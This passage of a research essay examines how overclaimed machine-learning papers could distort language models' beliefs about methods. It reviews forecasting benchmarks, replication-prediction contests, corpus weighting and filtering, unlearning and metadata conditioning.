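To test whether exaggerated papers have misled a model, researchers need correct answers from a source other than those papers. Most tests of what models believe about methods lack such answers. In the standard test, a model reads short descriptions of two research ideas and predicts which did better on a named benchmark. Researchers then grade the prediction against the results reported in the papers.

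### Choosing the better of two ideas

In 2025, a team of researchers built the first benchmark for this task. They paired ideas from conference papers, summarised each idea without its results, and used the papers' results to pick as the winner the idea that did better on most of several benchmarks. A pair might be two ways to jailbreak a chatbot (get it to break its safety rules). Annotators checked the 1,585 test pairs and rewrote or removed faulty ones, such as those where the idea with the higher score was marked as the winner even though lower was better. To stop models from remembering the answers, the team took test pairs only from papers published after the training data of its base model, GPT-4.1, ended.

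The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 other pairs and connected it to an agent that looked up related papers. This system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Untuned models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing, even with the same agent, so o3 hadn't learned enough about methods from its training data to pick the published winner. On pairs about language technology, 25 human experts scored 48.9% and the system scored 64.4%.

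The team also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not noticeably lower its accuracy. A language model suggested traits that the system might favour, such as complicated mathematics, and the team tested the 289 that were common enough. On average, the system scored 81.3% when the winner had more of the trait and 68.5% when the loser did, so it had evidently learned more than a few crude cues. But these checks could not show whether the published winner was really the better method.

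A smaller test avoided published results. It used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI agent and half from recruited researchers. Expert researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea, then compared it with a baseline. Excluding ties left 33 comparisons, and the system got 21 of them (63.6%) right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. Lopsided outcomes could also explain the score, since always choosing the baseline would have done equally well if 21 of the ideas had lost to their baselines.

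The fall from 77% to 63.6% probably reflects the subject matter rather than published labels having inflated the first score. The unpublished ideas were all about language technology, where the system had scored only 64.4% on published pairs.

### A larger test from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collected published benchmark scores. GPT-5 picked the winner in 61.1% of the test pairs, while an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other pairs picked it in 77.1%.

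To get these percentages, Mule and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. They give the chance level as 25%, which is right for a model that guesses independently each time. But a model with arbitrary preferences that don't depend on the order would score 50%, so GPT-5's lead over chance may be much smaller than it looks.

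GPT-5 may also have remembered some of the answers, because the main test set includes older papers. Its score fell to 46.0% on 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 or later. Part of the drop may be due to pairs with nearly equal scores, which Mule and colleagues included in this set but left out of the main test.

### Why published labels favour a credulous model

Suppose 100 papers each claim that a new method beats its baseline, and 60 of the claims would hold up in a re-evaluation. If a test takes its answers from the papers, the correct answer is "yes" all 100 times. The three invented models described earlier would get these Brier scores:

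| Model's forecasts | Score against the published results | Score against the re-evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 60% for every claim | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 80% for 50 claims, of which 40 hold up, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 hold up | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better, so the two sets of answers rank the models in opposite orders. The third model is the only one that can partly tell good claims from bad, but it comes last on the published results because scoring against them penalises every doubt, justified or not.

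A model that always forecasts *p* scores (1 − *p*)² against the published results, which improves as *p* rises to 100%. A developer who used this test to choose between models would pick the most credulous one, and training on the same labels would make a model more credulous.

### What a comparison cancels out

Comparing two ideas avoids part of this problem, because every pair has a loser and a model can't score well by believing everything. Suppose methods A and B have real gains of *a* and *b* over the same baseline, and their papers exaggerate these gains by *u* and *v*. The difference between the published gains is then

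(a + u) − (b + v) = (a − b) + (u − v)

If both teams reported the best of ten equally variable runs, *u* and *v* are about equal and cancel. They don't cancel if only one team compared its method with a badly tuned baseline. Muon and Soap, for example, had very different published speedups but about equal ones in the re-evaluation.

The reliability of the labels therefore depends on how much exaggeration varies from paper to paper. If the real differences and the differences in exaggeration are independent and normally distributed around zero, the published winner is the better method with probability

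1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between the published and real differences. If exaggeration varies as much as real merit, ρ is 0.71 and the labels are right 75% of the time. If it varies half as much, they are right 85% of the time. In the first case, a model that always knew the better method would score only 75%, and a model that had also learned how papers exaggerate could beat it.

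When both scores come from the same paper and the authors tuned only their own method, the error always favors the new method, so a model can gain points by guessing which idea is newer. On the easiest pairs, nearly all the models that Mule and colleagues trained did better when the newer idea had won. One model explained some choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Newer ideas may well be better on average, as Mule and colleagues suggest, but published scores can't show how much of the models' preference for them is justified.

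Comparisons between methods also can't show whether a model overestimates every gain. A model that predicted twice the real gain for each method would still rank them all correctly. It would pass the test and then give bad advice about whether a gain is worth the effort of switching.

### Labels from new experiments

In 2026, several teams ran the candidate methods themselves instead of relying on published results for labels. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. They asked models which program in each pair would score higher on the test data. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for a rule that always chose the more complex program.

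The program with the better score on data set aside during development won on the test data only 72.2% of the time, so even running the programs was an imperfect way to predict the winner. By that standard, the models' 61.5% accuracy from reading alone is quite good. The models were also more accurate when they stated more confidence, so their probabilities were somewhat informative.

Newer models can forecast the size of a change's effect as well as its direction. In the study of 269 changes to machine learning programs mentioned earlier, Bansal and colleagues gave five models the current program, its score and the proposed change, and asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts shared 49% of their variance with the real results. For Kimi K3, the weakest model, the figures were 69% and 13%.

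Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the real change was two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 forecast about 1.2 on average. But a well-calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern, because the largest results depend partly on luck and on details that are hard to foresee. Calibration depends on how large the real change was, on average, for a given forecast. With a straight-line fit, the average real change per unit of forecast change is the shared variance divided by the slope of the forecasts against the results. This is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5, so when it forecast a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8. For the other four models, the figure is 0.62 to 0.72. By this measure, all five models forecast changes that were somewhat too large, whether they expected a gain or a loss.

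*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers experiments closer to the subject of most method claims. They include 2,653 changes to how language models train or run, some of which didn't help. Claude Opus 5 ranked untested changes in five settings. When it had only a description of the setting and the change, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real gains, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. Adding records of earlier experiments from the same setting to its prompt raised the correlation to 0.77. In one setting, the correlations for 13 models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without the records, and all 13 models improved with them.

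A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a small language model, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. The variant instead made the model worse by 0.036 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error). Opus 5, without seeing any records, had forecast that it would be worse by 0.035. The existing recipe already used Muon, so there was little reason to expect the usual gain. This is only one case, but it suggests that Opus 5 had learned something about when Muon helps, and not just that it does.

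A model's judgement can also be tested through the choices it makes for an agent. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step and a language model chose which one to run. Across 20 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.684 with random choice to 0.711. Running all the candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the model's choices achieved about 42% of the possible improvement. Foster and colleagues had the model compare candidates because, in their early trials, models were unreliable at forecasting absolute scores.

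The labels in these four studies don't depend on what authors chose to publish. But most of the candidates are small modifications or complete programs that no paper has promoted. A model could predict their labels well and still be wrong about a famous method whose papers exaggerated its gains.

### Forecasting replications in other sciences

Social scientists have tested forecasts about published claims. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Center for Open Science, 2025) describes a competition in which teams built automated systems to estimate the probability that a published finding would replicate in new data. The teams saw each claim with some basic statistics, such as its effect size, but the replication results were not yet public.

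A failed replication in the social and behavioural sciences can be strong evidence against the original claim, unlike most failed attempts by AI agents to reproduce a paper. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive findings. The attempts had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but only 151 findings (55.1%) replicated.

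A forecast of 50% for every claim scores 0.25, so a system has to beat that to be of any use. The competition had three rounds, and the last column of this table compares the fifth of claims that the systems rated highest with the fifth they rated lowest:

| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Difference in replication rate, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
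| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

The teams received each round's results before the next round, which may have helped them in round 2. But claims that failed to replicate still got scores that were too high, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The organisers want systems to score consistently below 0.20 before automated forecasts are used to help evaluate research.

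To explain the weaker third round, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

*Uncertainty* is r(1 − r), where *r* is the share of claims that hold up. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate claims that hold up from those that don't. For the three invented models, 60 of 100 claims hold up, so uncertainty is 0.24. The model that always forecasts 60% scores 0.24. The model that always forecasts 90% adds a calibration error of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 and scores 0.33. The model that separates the claims into two groups has a resolution of 0.04, which lowers its score to 0.20.

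In round 3, the systems were still fairly good at separating claims that replicated from those that did not, but their calibration was worse. The organisers suggest that the systems may have expected a replication rate like those of earlier rounds, which was about ten points too high. The claims also came from a different project on health behaviour, and 41 claims are too few for firm conclusions.

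A language model's forecasts about machine learning claims should have to beat a simple rule, perhaps one based on the number of seeds and whether the authors tuned the baseline separately, because complicated systems don't always forecast better than simple ones. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.216 for a statistical measure called predictive power, slightly better than the 0.220 of prediction markets, where people bet on whether findings will replicate.

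Good calibration in one field may not carry over to another. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict 405 results in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. The models got 14 to 26% right, and human experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were, unlike in Zheng and colleagues' comparisons of programs. The correct answers came from published papers, so these figures don't measure how well the models or the experts predict results that replicate.

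A model can also correctly predict which effects exist but misjudge their size. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments, many of which were published after GPT-4's training data ended. Bansal and colleagues note that such predictions overestimated the effects.

### A calibration test for method claims

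Nobody appears to have published a test that combines the useful features of these studies for machine learning methods. Such a test would compare a model's forecasts about published claims for methods with the results of independent re-evaluations that appeared after the model's training data ended. The model should have no internet access, because otherwise it could look up the answers.

Each question would have to state the conditions under which the claim counts as true. "Muon is faster than AdamW" is too vague, as the conflicting results on Muon show. A better question would be whether AdamW needs at least 1.2 times as much data as Muon to reach the same loss at 1.2 billion parameters, with each optimiser tuned separately.

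The date of the original claim also affects what the test measures. If the claim and the re-evaluation are both newer than the training data, the test measures how well the model can judge an unfamiliar method. If only the re-evaluation is newer, the test also measures what the model absorbed from years of papers repeating the claim. Testing both kinds of claim would help separate poor judgement from the effects of exposure to those papers. Researchers could also ask about a well-known method twice, once by name and once by a description that omits the name. If naming the method raised the model's forecast well above what the re-evaluation supported, the method's reputation would be a likely cause.

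The model should give both a probability that the claim holds and an expected size for the gain, with a range. The five optimisers in the earlier table show why size and ranking need separate scores. For simplicity, take the real speedups as 1.3 for Muon and Soap, 1.2 for Mars and Cautious AdamW, and 1 for Sophia. A model that repeated the published claims would be wrong by 0.68 on average. One that cut every claimed gain to a quarter, so that a speedup of 2 became 1.25, would be wrong by only 0.12, but it would still rank Soap last when Soap was one of the two best. (Current models have probably read that re-evaluation, so these optimisers would be no use in a real test.)

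A model's stated forecasts are only part of what it believes, so a second version of the test could give an agent a small computing budget and several methods to choose from, as Foster and colleagues did with programs, and record which methods it tries and when it abandons them. An agent that says a method has a 40% chance of working but always tries it first may be relying on the method's reputation, or may expect a large gain if it works. To distinguish these explanations, the test would need methods with similar potential gains.

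Re-evaluators tend to pick areas where they suspect problems, so a test built from existing re-evaluations would favour models that doubt everything. Researchers should ideally draw claims at random from the literature and re-evaluate them all, or at least report resolution (how well a model separates claims that hold up from claims that don't) separately from the overall score.

The test would also need to be fairly large. The second and third invented models have expected scores of 0.24 and 0.20, and an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them would require about 160 independent claims. Wen's team covered ten optimisers in one study, so testing that many claims would take at least 16 studies of that size, and more in practice because claims tested in the same study are not fully independent. Writing good questions is expensive even without new experiments.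 Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on their 405 questions.

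## Removing or down-weighting unreliable papers

If a test showed that a model had absorbed inflated claims, the most direct response would be to train the next model on fewer of the papers that made them. Developers already choose which documents go into a pretraining corpus and how often each one appears. To reduce overclaims this way, they would need to know which papers to trust, and even that would not be enough for some kinds of inflation.

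### The weighted objective

Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on document *i* for a model with parameters θ, meaning the total penalty for its predictions of that document's tokens. Training with document weights minimises

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where wᵢ is the weight of document *i* and is never negative. A weight of 3 has about the same effect as three copies of the document, and a weight of 0.5 as including it with a probability of one half. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which parameters minimise the sum, so only the relative weights matter.

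Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, filtered a large collection of web pages scored for educational value, keeping only those that scored at least 3, about a quarter of the total. This cutoff gave a page that just reached 3 the same weight as the best page in the collection and excluded pages that scored just below 3.

A developer who gave every document its own weight would have billions of weights to choose. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, explain that most work on pretraining data therefore divides the corpus into *domains*, such as code, encyclopedias and papers, and gives each domain a single weight. This is manageable, but lowering the weight of the domain "arXiv papers" reduces the influence of a careful re-evaluation as much as that of an overclaimed paper.

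### How developers set the weights

The best-documented recent example is *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model. Its developers scored web pages with a *quality classifier*, a small model trained to tell good text from bad. The examples of good text were mostly chatbot conversations and simple explanations from an online forum, and the examples of bad text came from ordinary web pages. Such a classifier can recognise a clear explanation, but it isn't trained to check whether the explanation is correct. It may not measure clarity well either. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed another widely used classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

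To choose the domain weights, the Olmo team trained many small models, each on a different mixture, and measured their performance on benchmark tasks. It then fitted a curve that predicted performance from the mixture and searched for the mixture with the highest predicted performance. A domain gained weight if it raised predicted performance, whether or not the claims in its documents were true.

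Within each web topic, the team also repeated the better pages. In one illustration, it discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times. For Chinese text, *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a simpler version that removes the worst documents and repeats the best.

Developers mostly weight papers by source. Olmo 3's pool contained 21.4 billion tokens of arXiv papers and its training mixture contained 50.8 billion, so each paper was used about 2.4 times on average. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), a category of mainly academic papers makes up 16.69% of the planned text in the first stage of training and 5.94% in the last. Some developers also filter papers individually, but usually for qualities other than reliability. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describe scientific corpora in which a small classifier sorted documents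 by field and helped to remove those without educational content.

The closest case to weighting by reliability is *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance. The team had a language model score arXiv papers from 1 to 10, with instructions that covered scientific rigour and support for the claims, but also novelty, coherence and fluent writing. They dropped papers that scored below 8 and used the remaining 356,000 or so to make fine-tuning data on academic writing. For their pretraining corpus of 1.8 million papers, they removed only clearly defective ones. The scoring model only read the papers, so it could not have noticed an untuned baseline that the text didn't mention.

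No laboratory appears to have reported weighting papers by whether their results held up in a reproduction or re-evaluation. At least one group has excluded submissions marked as withdrawn, a related but much cruder step. The developers of the strongest models publish little about their training data, so some may do more than they disclose.

### Signs that a paper is reliable

A developer who wanted to weight papers individually would need a signal that exists for most papers and that authors can't easily fake.

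A successful, independently audited reproduction is the most direct signal that a paper is reliable, though it usually doesn't test the lead over the baseline. Authors could also prepare for the check by releasing code that fixes the seed of their luckiest run, so that everyone who runs it gets the published number. A checker could change the seed and tune the baseline, but that is closer to a re-evaluation and takes more work than a reproduction.

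Released code is much easier to observe. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports attempts to reproduce 22 papers. Six of the seven with both code and data were at least partly reproducible, compared with a third of the 15 that had only data. With so few papers, the true rate for those with both could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. Releasing code makes a paper easier to check, but not more likely to be right. Raff (2022) complains in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* that reviewers often take the presence of code as proof of reproducibility, and that conferences encourage this by asking them to tick a box.

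Authors can pass a check for released code by releasing very little. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), released code is often incomplete or only a skeleton, though it should include the scripts for tuning and for running the baselines. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) found accessible code for only 12.2% of the studies it reviewed, most of them medical, and higher rates of sharing did not necessarily mean better repositories. Giving more weight to papers that release any code at all would probably lead to more incomplete releases.

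Independent use as a baseline looks more promising, because another group has often had to run the method. But nobody appears to have measured how well this signal predicts reliability, and overclaimed methods may be attractive baselines because authors benefit from a competitor that is famous but easy to beat. The signal should therefore depend on how the method performs in later papers, not how many include it. A group could also inflate the count by comparing its new methods with its own old ones. A developer would have to exclude papers with shared authors, and even then friendly groups could use each other's methods.

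Publication at a selective venue shows that reviewers approved of a paper, but reviewers rarely rerun experiments. Christodoulou and colleagues found weak statistical evidence in medical imaging papers from a selective conference. Authors can also resubmit a rejected paper until some set of reviewers accepts it. If reviewers prefer favourable results, giving accepted papers more weight strengthens publication selection.

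Researchers disagree about whether citation counts are related to replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) concluded that findings in psychology, economics and social science that fail to replicate are cited more than those that replicate. Raff (2022) reanalysed the data in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* and disputed this conclusion. The original analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the citation counts equals their mean, but the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. It also pooled fields with very different citation habits. Using a model that treated the fields separately and followed citations year by year, Raff found no relationship between replication and citations in the three original fields and a positive one in medicine.

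Raff tried to implement 255 machine learning papers. The papers he could reproduce had higher citation rates, and so did papers with code. But he counted a paper as reproducible if he could rebuild its method from the description, and clear descriptions may attract citations because other people can use them. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the gains reported in heavily cited papers are inflated.

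Citation counts also match reviewers' opinions only weakly, and *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) concludes that neither is a definitive measure of quality. *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) tests a similar signal for web pages, combining a quality score with how central a site is in the network of links between sites. It also tests the reverse, favouring good pages on less central sites. Favouring good papers with fewer citations might make sense too, since a re-evaluation may get far fewer citations than the claims it corrects. Researchers can also manipulate citation counts through self-citation and agreements between groups, and a language model can add references to a draft with almost no effort.

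An overstatement score such as RIGOURATE's would be available for every paper, but it doesn't test the experiments, and authors could lower it by softening the wording without changing the reported result. That would at least make the abstract's stated certainty more accurate, which gaming the other signals would not do.

### Predicting which claims will hold up

A developer could train a model to estimate the probability that a claim will replicate from many signals instead of one. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise a prominent attempt of this kind in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. A team trained a model on the text of 388 papers, mostly in psychology, that other researchers had already tried to replicate, and used it to score more than 14,000 other papers. The team proposed using such scores to decide which studies to replicate by hand.

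In a letter to the journal, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues object first to the training data. The model was trained on a few hundred papers, which is a very small set, and all of them had seemed important enough for someone to replicate. Most had appeared in prestigious journals. The 14,000 papers came from quite different journals and subfields. The model's creators had trained it on one subfield and tested it on another, but both were part of the same unusual set. The creators also recommended the model for studies that are especially hard to replicate, such as those that took years, which are even less likely to resemble the training papers.

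The second objection is that the model relied on the style of the language, as a separate analysis by Mottelson and Kontogiorgos found. Style varies between subfields and regions, so a score based on it may not carry over between them, and authors can change their style without changing their experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people use it to make decisions. They doubt that machine learning will ever be suitable for important decisions about replicability.

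Later results partly support this. The amount of data has hardly grown. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on 402 replication outcomes, 252 of them from psychology, with 41 features per claim, including the statistics, authors and venue. Programs and human experts traded bets on whether claims would replicate. These mixed markets generally did as well as or better than the programs alone, but not in marketing or education, and each discipline had only five test claims. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science told The New York Times (2026) that automated predictions were "still not that impressive".

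The public forecasting competition described earlier, however, shows that some prediction is possible. The Center for Open Science reports that the median team's AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round, hardly better than guessing, to 0.66 in the second. The poorer calibration in the third round, which used claims from a different project, fits the first objection.

A filter can be useful even if it misclassifies some papers. If a developer scored 1,000 claims, 600 of them sound, with an AUC of 0.66 and dropped the half with the lowest scores, about 355 sound and 145 unsound claims would remain. The share of sound claims would rise from 60% to 71%, which is a real improvement, but the developer would lose 245 sound claims. This estimate assumes that the scores of sound and unsound claims follow normal distributions with the same spread. It also assumes that the score works as well on machine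 learning papers as it did on social science, which nobody has shown.

Gaming may be less of a problem for training weights than for funding decisions, because authors rarely know how a developer weights their papers and gain little from a high weight. They would gain more if recommendations from research models started to bring users and citations to their methods.

### Why a lower weight doesn't correct an inflated gain

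Now suppose that developers could identify the affected papers perfectly. Method A has a true gain of 0.3 points over its baseline. Many groups measure the gain, each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a result is published only if it exceeds 0.5. With μ for the true gain, σ for the standard deviation and *c* for the cut-off, the average published gain is

μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ

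Here *a* is 0.4, φ(a) is 0.368 and 1 − Φ(a) is 0.345, so about a third of the results are published. Their average is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.368 / 0.345, or about 0.83.

A weighted average of the published gains is Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of paper i and xᵢ is its published gain. If a developer halves the weight of every paper about A, the factor of ½ cancels and the average stays at 0.83. Unequal weights don't solve the problem either, because every published gain is above 0.5, so any weighted average of them is too, even if all the weight goes to the smallest.

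Favouring careful papers helps somewhat. If some groups average 25 measurements, their noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Under the same cut-off, their published gains would average 0.54, which is much closer to the true gain but still nearly double it. Favouring the most convincing results increases the exaggeration, since published gains above 1 point average 1.23. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* argues that, in science generally, a stricter threshold for publication makes published findings more replicable because it favours studies with more statistical power, but that this is a different aim from limiting publication bias. A filter that keeps only claims likely to replicate could therefore make a model more accurate about which methods help but less accurate about how much they help.

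Lowering the weight of the papers that introduce method A makes other evidence about A count for more. If later papers report A as a baseline, the model may learn a more realistic figure from them. Without such evidence, it learns less about A and has to rely on what it has learned about similar methods, much of which comes from papers that went through the same selection.

Recovering the true gain requires either the missing results or an explicit model of the selection. In this example, the unpublished two-thirds of the results average about 0.02, and adding them brings the overall average back to 0.3. Without those results, someone who knows the cut-off and the noise can solve the formula above for μ and work back from 0.83 to 0.3. This correction depends on accurate assumptions. If they wrongly believe that the cut-off was 0.25, they will get 0.65.

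The two approaches also work together. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) used simulations modelled on a large set of social science replications to test statistical methods that correct for bias in an original study. When these methods combined the original with one replication, their estimates were close to unbiased. In the real data, the estimates were much nearer to the replication's result than to the original's. López-Nicolás also found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion.

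Weighting papers can account for selective publication if the corpus contains at least some unfavourable results. In the earlier example of 20 favourable papers and two unfavourable ones, where researchers wrote up only a tenth of the unfavourable results, a developer could give each favourable paper a weight of 0.1. Each side would then have a total weight of 2, and the best-fitting probability of a favourable result would fall from 91% to 50%. But the developer would have to learn the one-in-ten rate from a source outside the corpus. And if nobody had published an unfavourable result, the best-fitting probability would be 100% whatever the weights.

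### What filtering would cost

Down-weighting a paper reduces the influence of everything in it, including the parts that are reliable. A paper whose reported gain is inflated by half a point may still be the only full description of its method, with the equations, the settings that made training unstable and the variations that didn't work. A model that never saw the paper might not recognise the method in someone's code or be able to explain why it fails. Published papers already contain little information about such failures.

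Removing the paper may not remove its claim from the corpus. If 20 later papers and some blog posts repeat the figure of 1.2 points, those repetitions stay unless the developer finds and filters them too. The training data would then contain the claim without the description of the experiment.

Weighting papers by whether their code is released would also favour groups that employ engineers, because it takes time to turn research code into something that strangers can run. In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023) found that the share of papers with code at major conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021, and that the top 1% of cited papers at NeurIPS consistently had code. Weighting by code would therefore often add to the influence of papers that already have plenty. But the bias doesn't always favour well-funded groups, because concerns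 about intellectual property discourage some authors from releasing code, and companies probably have more of these concerns than universities.

Direct checks avoid this bias only if someone runs them on a fair sample of papers, and so far they cover very few. Olmo 3's pool held 3.95 million arXiv documents, nearly 1,800 times as many as the ICML 2026 challenge examined, although this compares only scale because the pool covers all of arXiv's subjects up to 2023. If developers gave extra weight to the papers that passed, they would mostly favour recent methods that need few resources to test. Giving less weight to every paper without a verdict would down-weight nearly the whole literature.

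### Leaving the corpus alone and correcting later

These drawbacks are a reason to train on everything instead and correct the model's errors afterwards. A developer who later finds that a filter was wrong has to pretrain again. A model trained on the overclaimed papers will have learned their methods, and may have learned from results in later papers that some perform worse than claimed. Developers can also correct a finished model as new re-evaluations appear.

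The weak point of this policy is that false beliefs can be hard to remove. Developers can't rely on the model to discount bad papers by itself, because the models in Thelwall's test recognised so few retracted papers. *Unlearning*, which trains a model to stop giving certain answers, also has problems. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested it on claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. They wrote two differently worded sets of questions about the same claims, trained the model to forget the answers to one set, and checked whether it had also forgotten the answers to the other.

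In most cases, unlearning hadn't removed the claim. For the retracted papers, one method cut the accuracy of the open model OLMo-3-7B from 88% to 45% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 85% to 78% on the others. The model had mostly lost particular question-and-answer pairs and kept the claim. Another method worked on both sets of questions in a Llama model, cutting accuracy on those not used for unlearning from 76% to 13%. But the model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU also fell, from 65% to 51%, so the method had removed a good deal of true information as well.

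A claim can also be corrected by replacing it instead of erasing it. Slocum and colleagues were able to replace models' true beliefs with false ones by training on thousands of documents, and nothing in their method requires the new belief to be false. Overwriting "1.2 points" with "0.2 points" might therefore work where unlearning fails. It would take a large set of documents for each claim, and someone would first have to establish that 0.2 is right.

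The case for leaving ordinary overclaimed papers in the training data is therefore fairly strong. A filter with current accuracy would discard many sound papers, and even a perfect one couldn't change 0.83 to 0.3. The case is much weaker for papers with fabricated experiments, withdrawn papers and multiple papers that report the same study. These add little knowledge of methods that the rest of the corpus lacks, and removing them before training leaves developers fewer false claims to find and overwrite later.

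## Labelling papers, rewriting claims and adding missing results

Developers who keep overclaimed papers in the corpus can still change what a model learns from them. They could label the paper on method A as unconfirmed, rewrite its abstract to include the conditions that produced the 1.2 points, or add the re-evaluation that found 0.2. Researchers have studied labelling the most, though mainly as a way to make training more efficient.

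### Metadata conditioning

In *metadata conditioning*, a short label such as a source address or a quality score precedes each document during training. The model learns to predict the text given the label, so its penalty for each token is −log p(token | label, earlier text). There is usually no penalty for failing to predict the label itself. If papers carried reliability labels, a model could learn that papers labelled "unconfirmed" often report leads of 1.2 points, while those labelled "re-evaluated" often report leads of 0.2 points.

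People rarely put such labels in their questions, though, and a model trained only on labelled text does worse on questions without them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) therefore put source addresses such as en.wikipedia.org before the documents for the first 90% of training and removed them for the last 10%, the *cooldown phase*. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. When the team kept the labels to the end, the average on unlabelled questions fell to 50.3%.

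Random strings worked as well as real web addresses, as long as documents from the same site shared a string. The labels apparently helped by showing which documents came from the same site. A model might therefore learn what a reliability label means from the papers that carry it, whatever the label's wording.

Each figure for the efficiency gain comes from one training run, which is a common weakness, although Gao and colleagues argue that variation between runs is small. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) could not reproduce the gain in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. In their test, the method with the cooldown averaged 46.7% on nine benchmarks, the same as ordinary training. They used different training data and testing software, which may explain the disagreement.

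A variant tested by Fan and colleagues did help. It used full addresses and scattered the unlabelled documents throughout training instead of saving them for the end. The model averaged 47.8% when each prompt included five worked examples, and it matched ordinary training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion. Without the examples it scored 46.9%, hardly better than the ordinary model's 46.7%.

They also tested quality scores, which rated each document's educational value from 0 to 5 and are closer to what a developer would want for overclaimed papers. These scores did not speed up training, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit. But a classifier assigned the scores from the document's text alone, so they may have added little that the model couldn't work out from the same text. The outcome of a re-evaluation is new information, so this experiment is only weak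 evidence against labelling papers with it.

Labels can also influence a finished model's answers. Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before questions from a common-sense test, and their model's score rose from 54.7% to 60.9%. When they instead used the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, the score fell to 53.6%. A developer could put the label for re-evaluated results before every question about methods, though nobody appears to have tried this.

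### When labels hurt

Labels can make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is reading. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using sentences from artificial grammars. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined a sentence's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices, and half of the training sentences had labels. The team then gave the models the beginnings of unlabelled sentences and measured how often the models completed them grammatically.

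| Choices revealed by the labels | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
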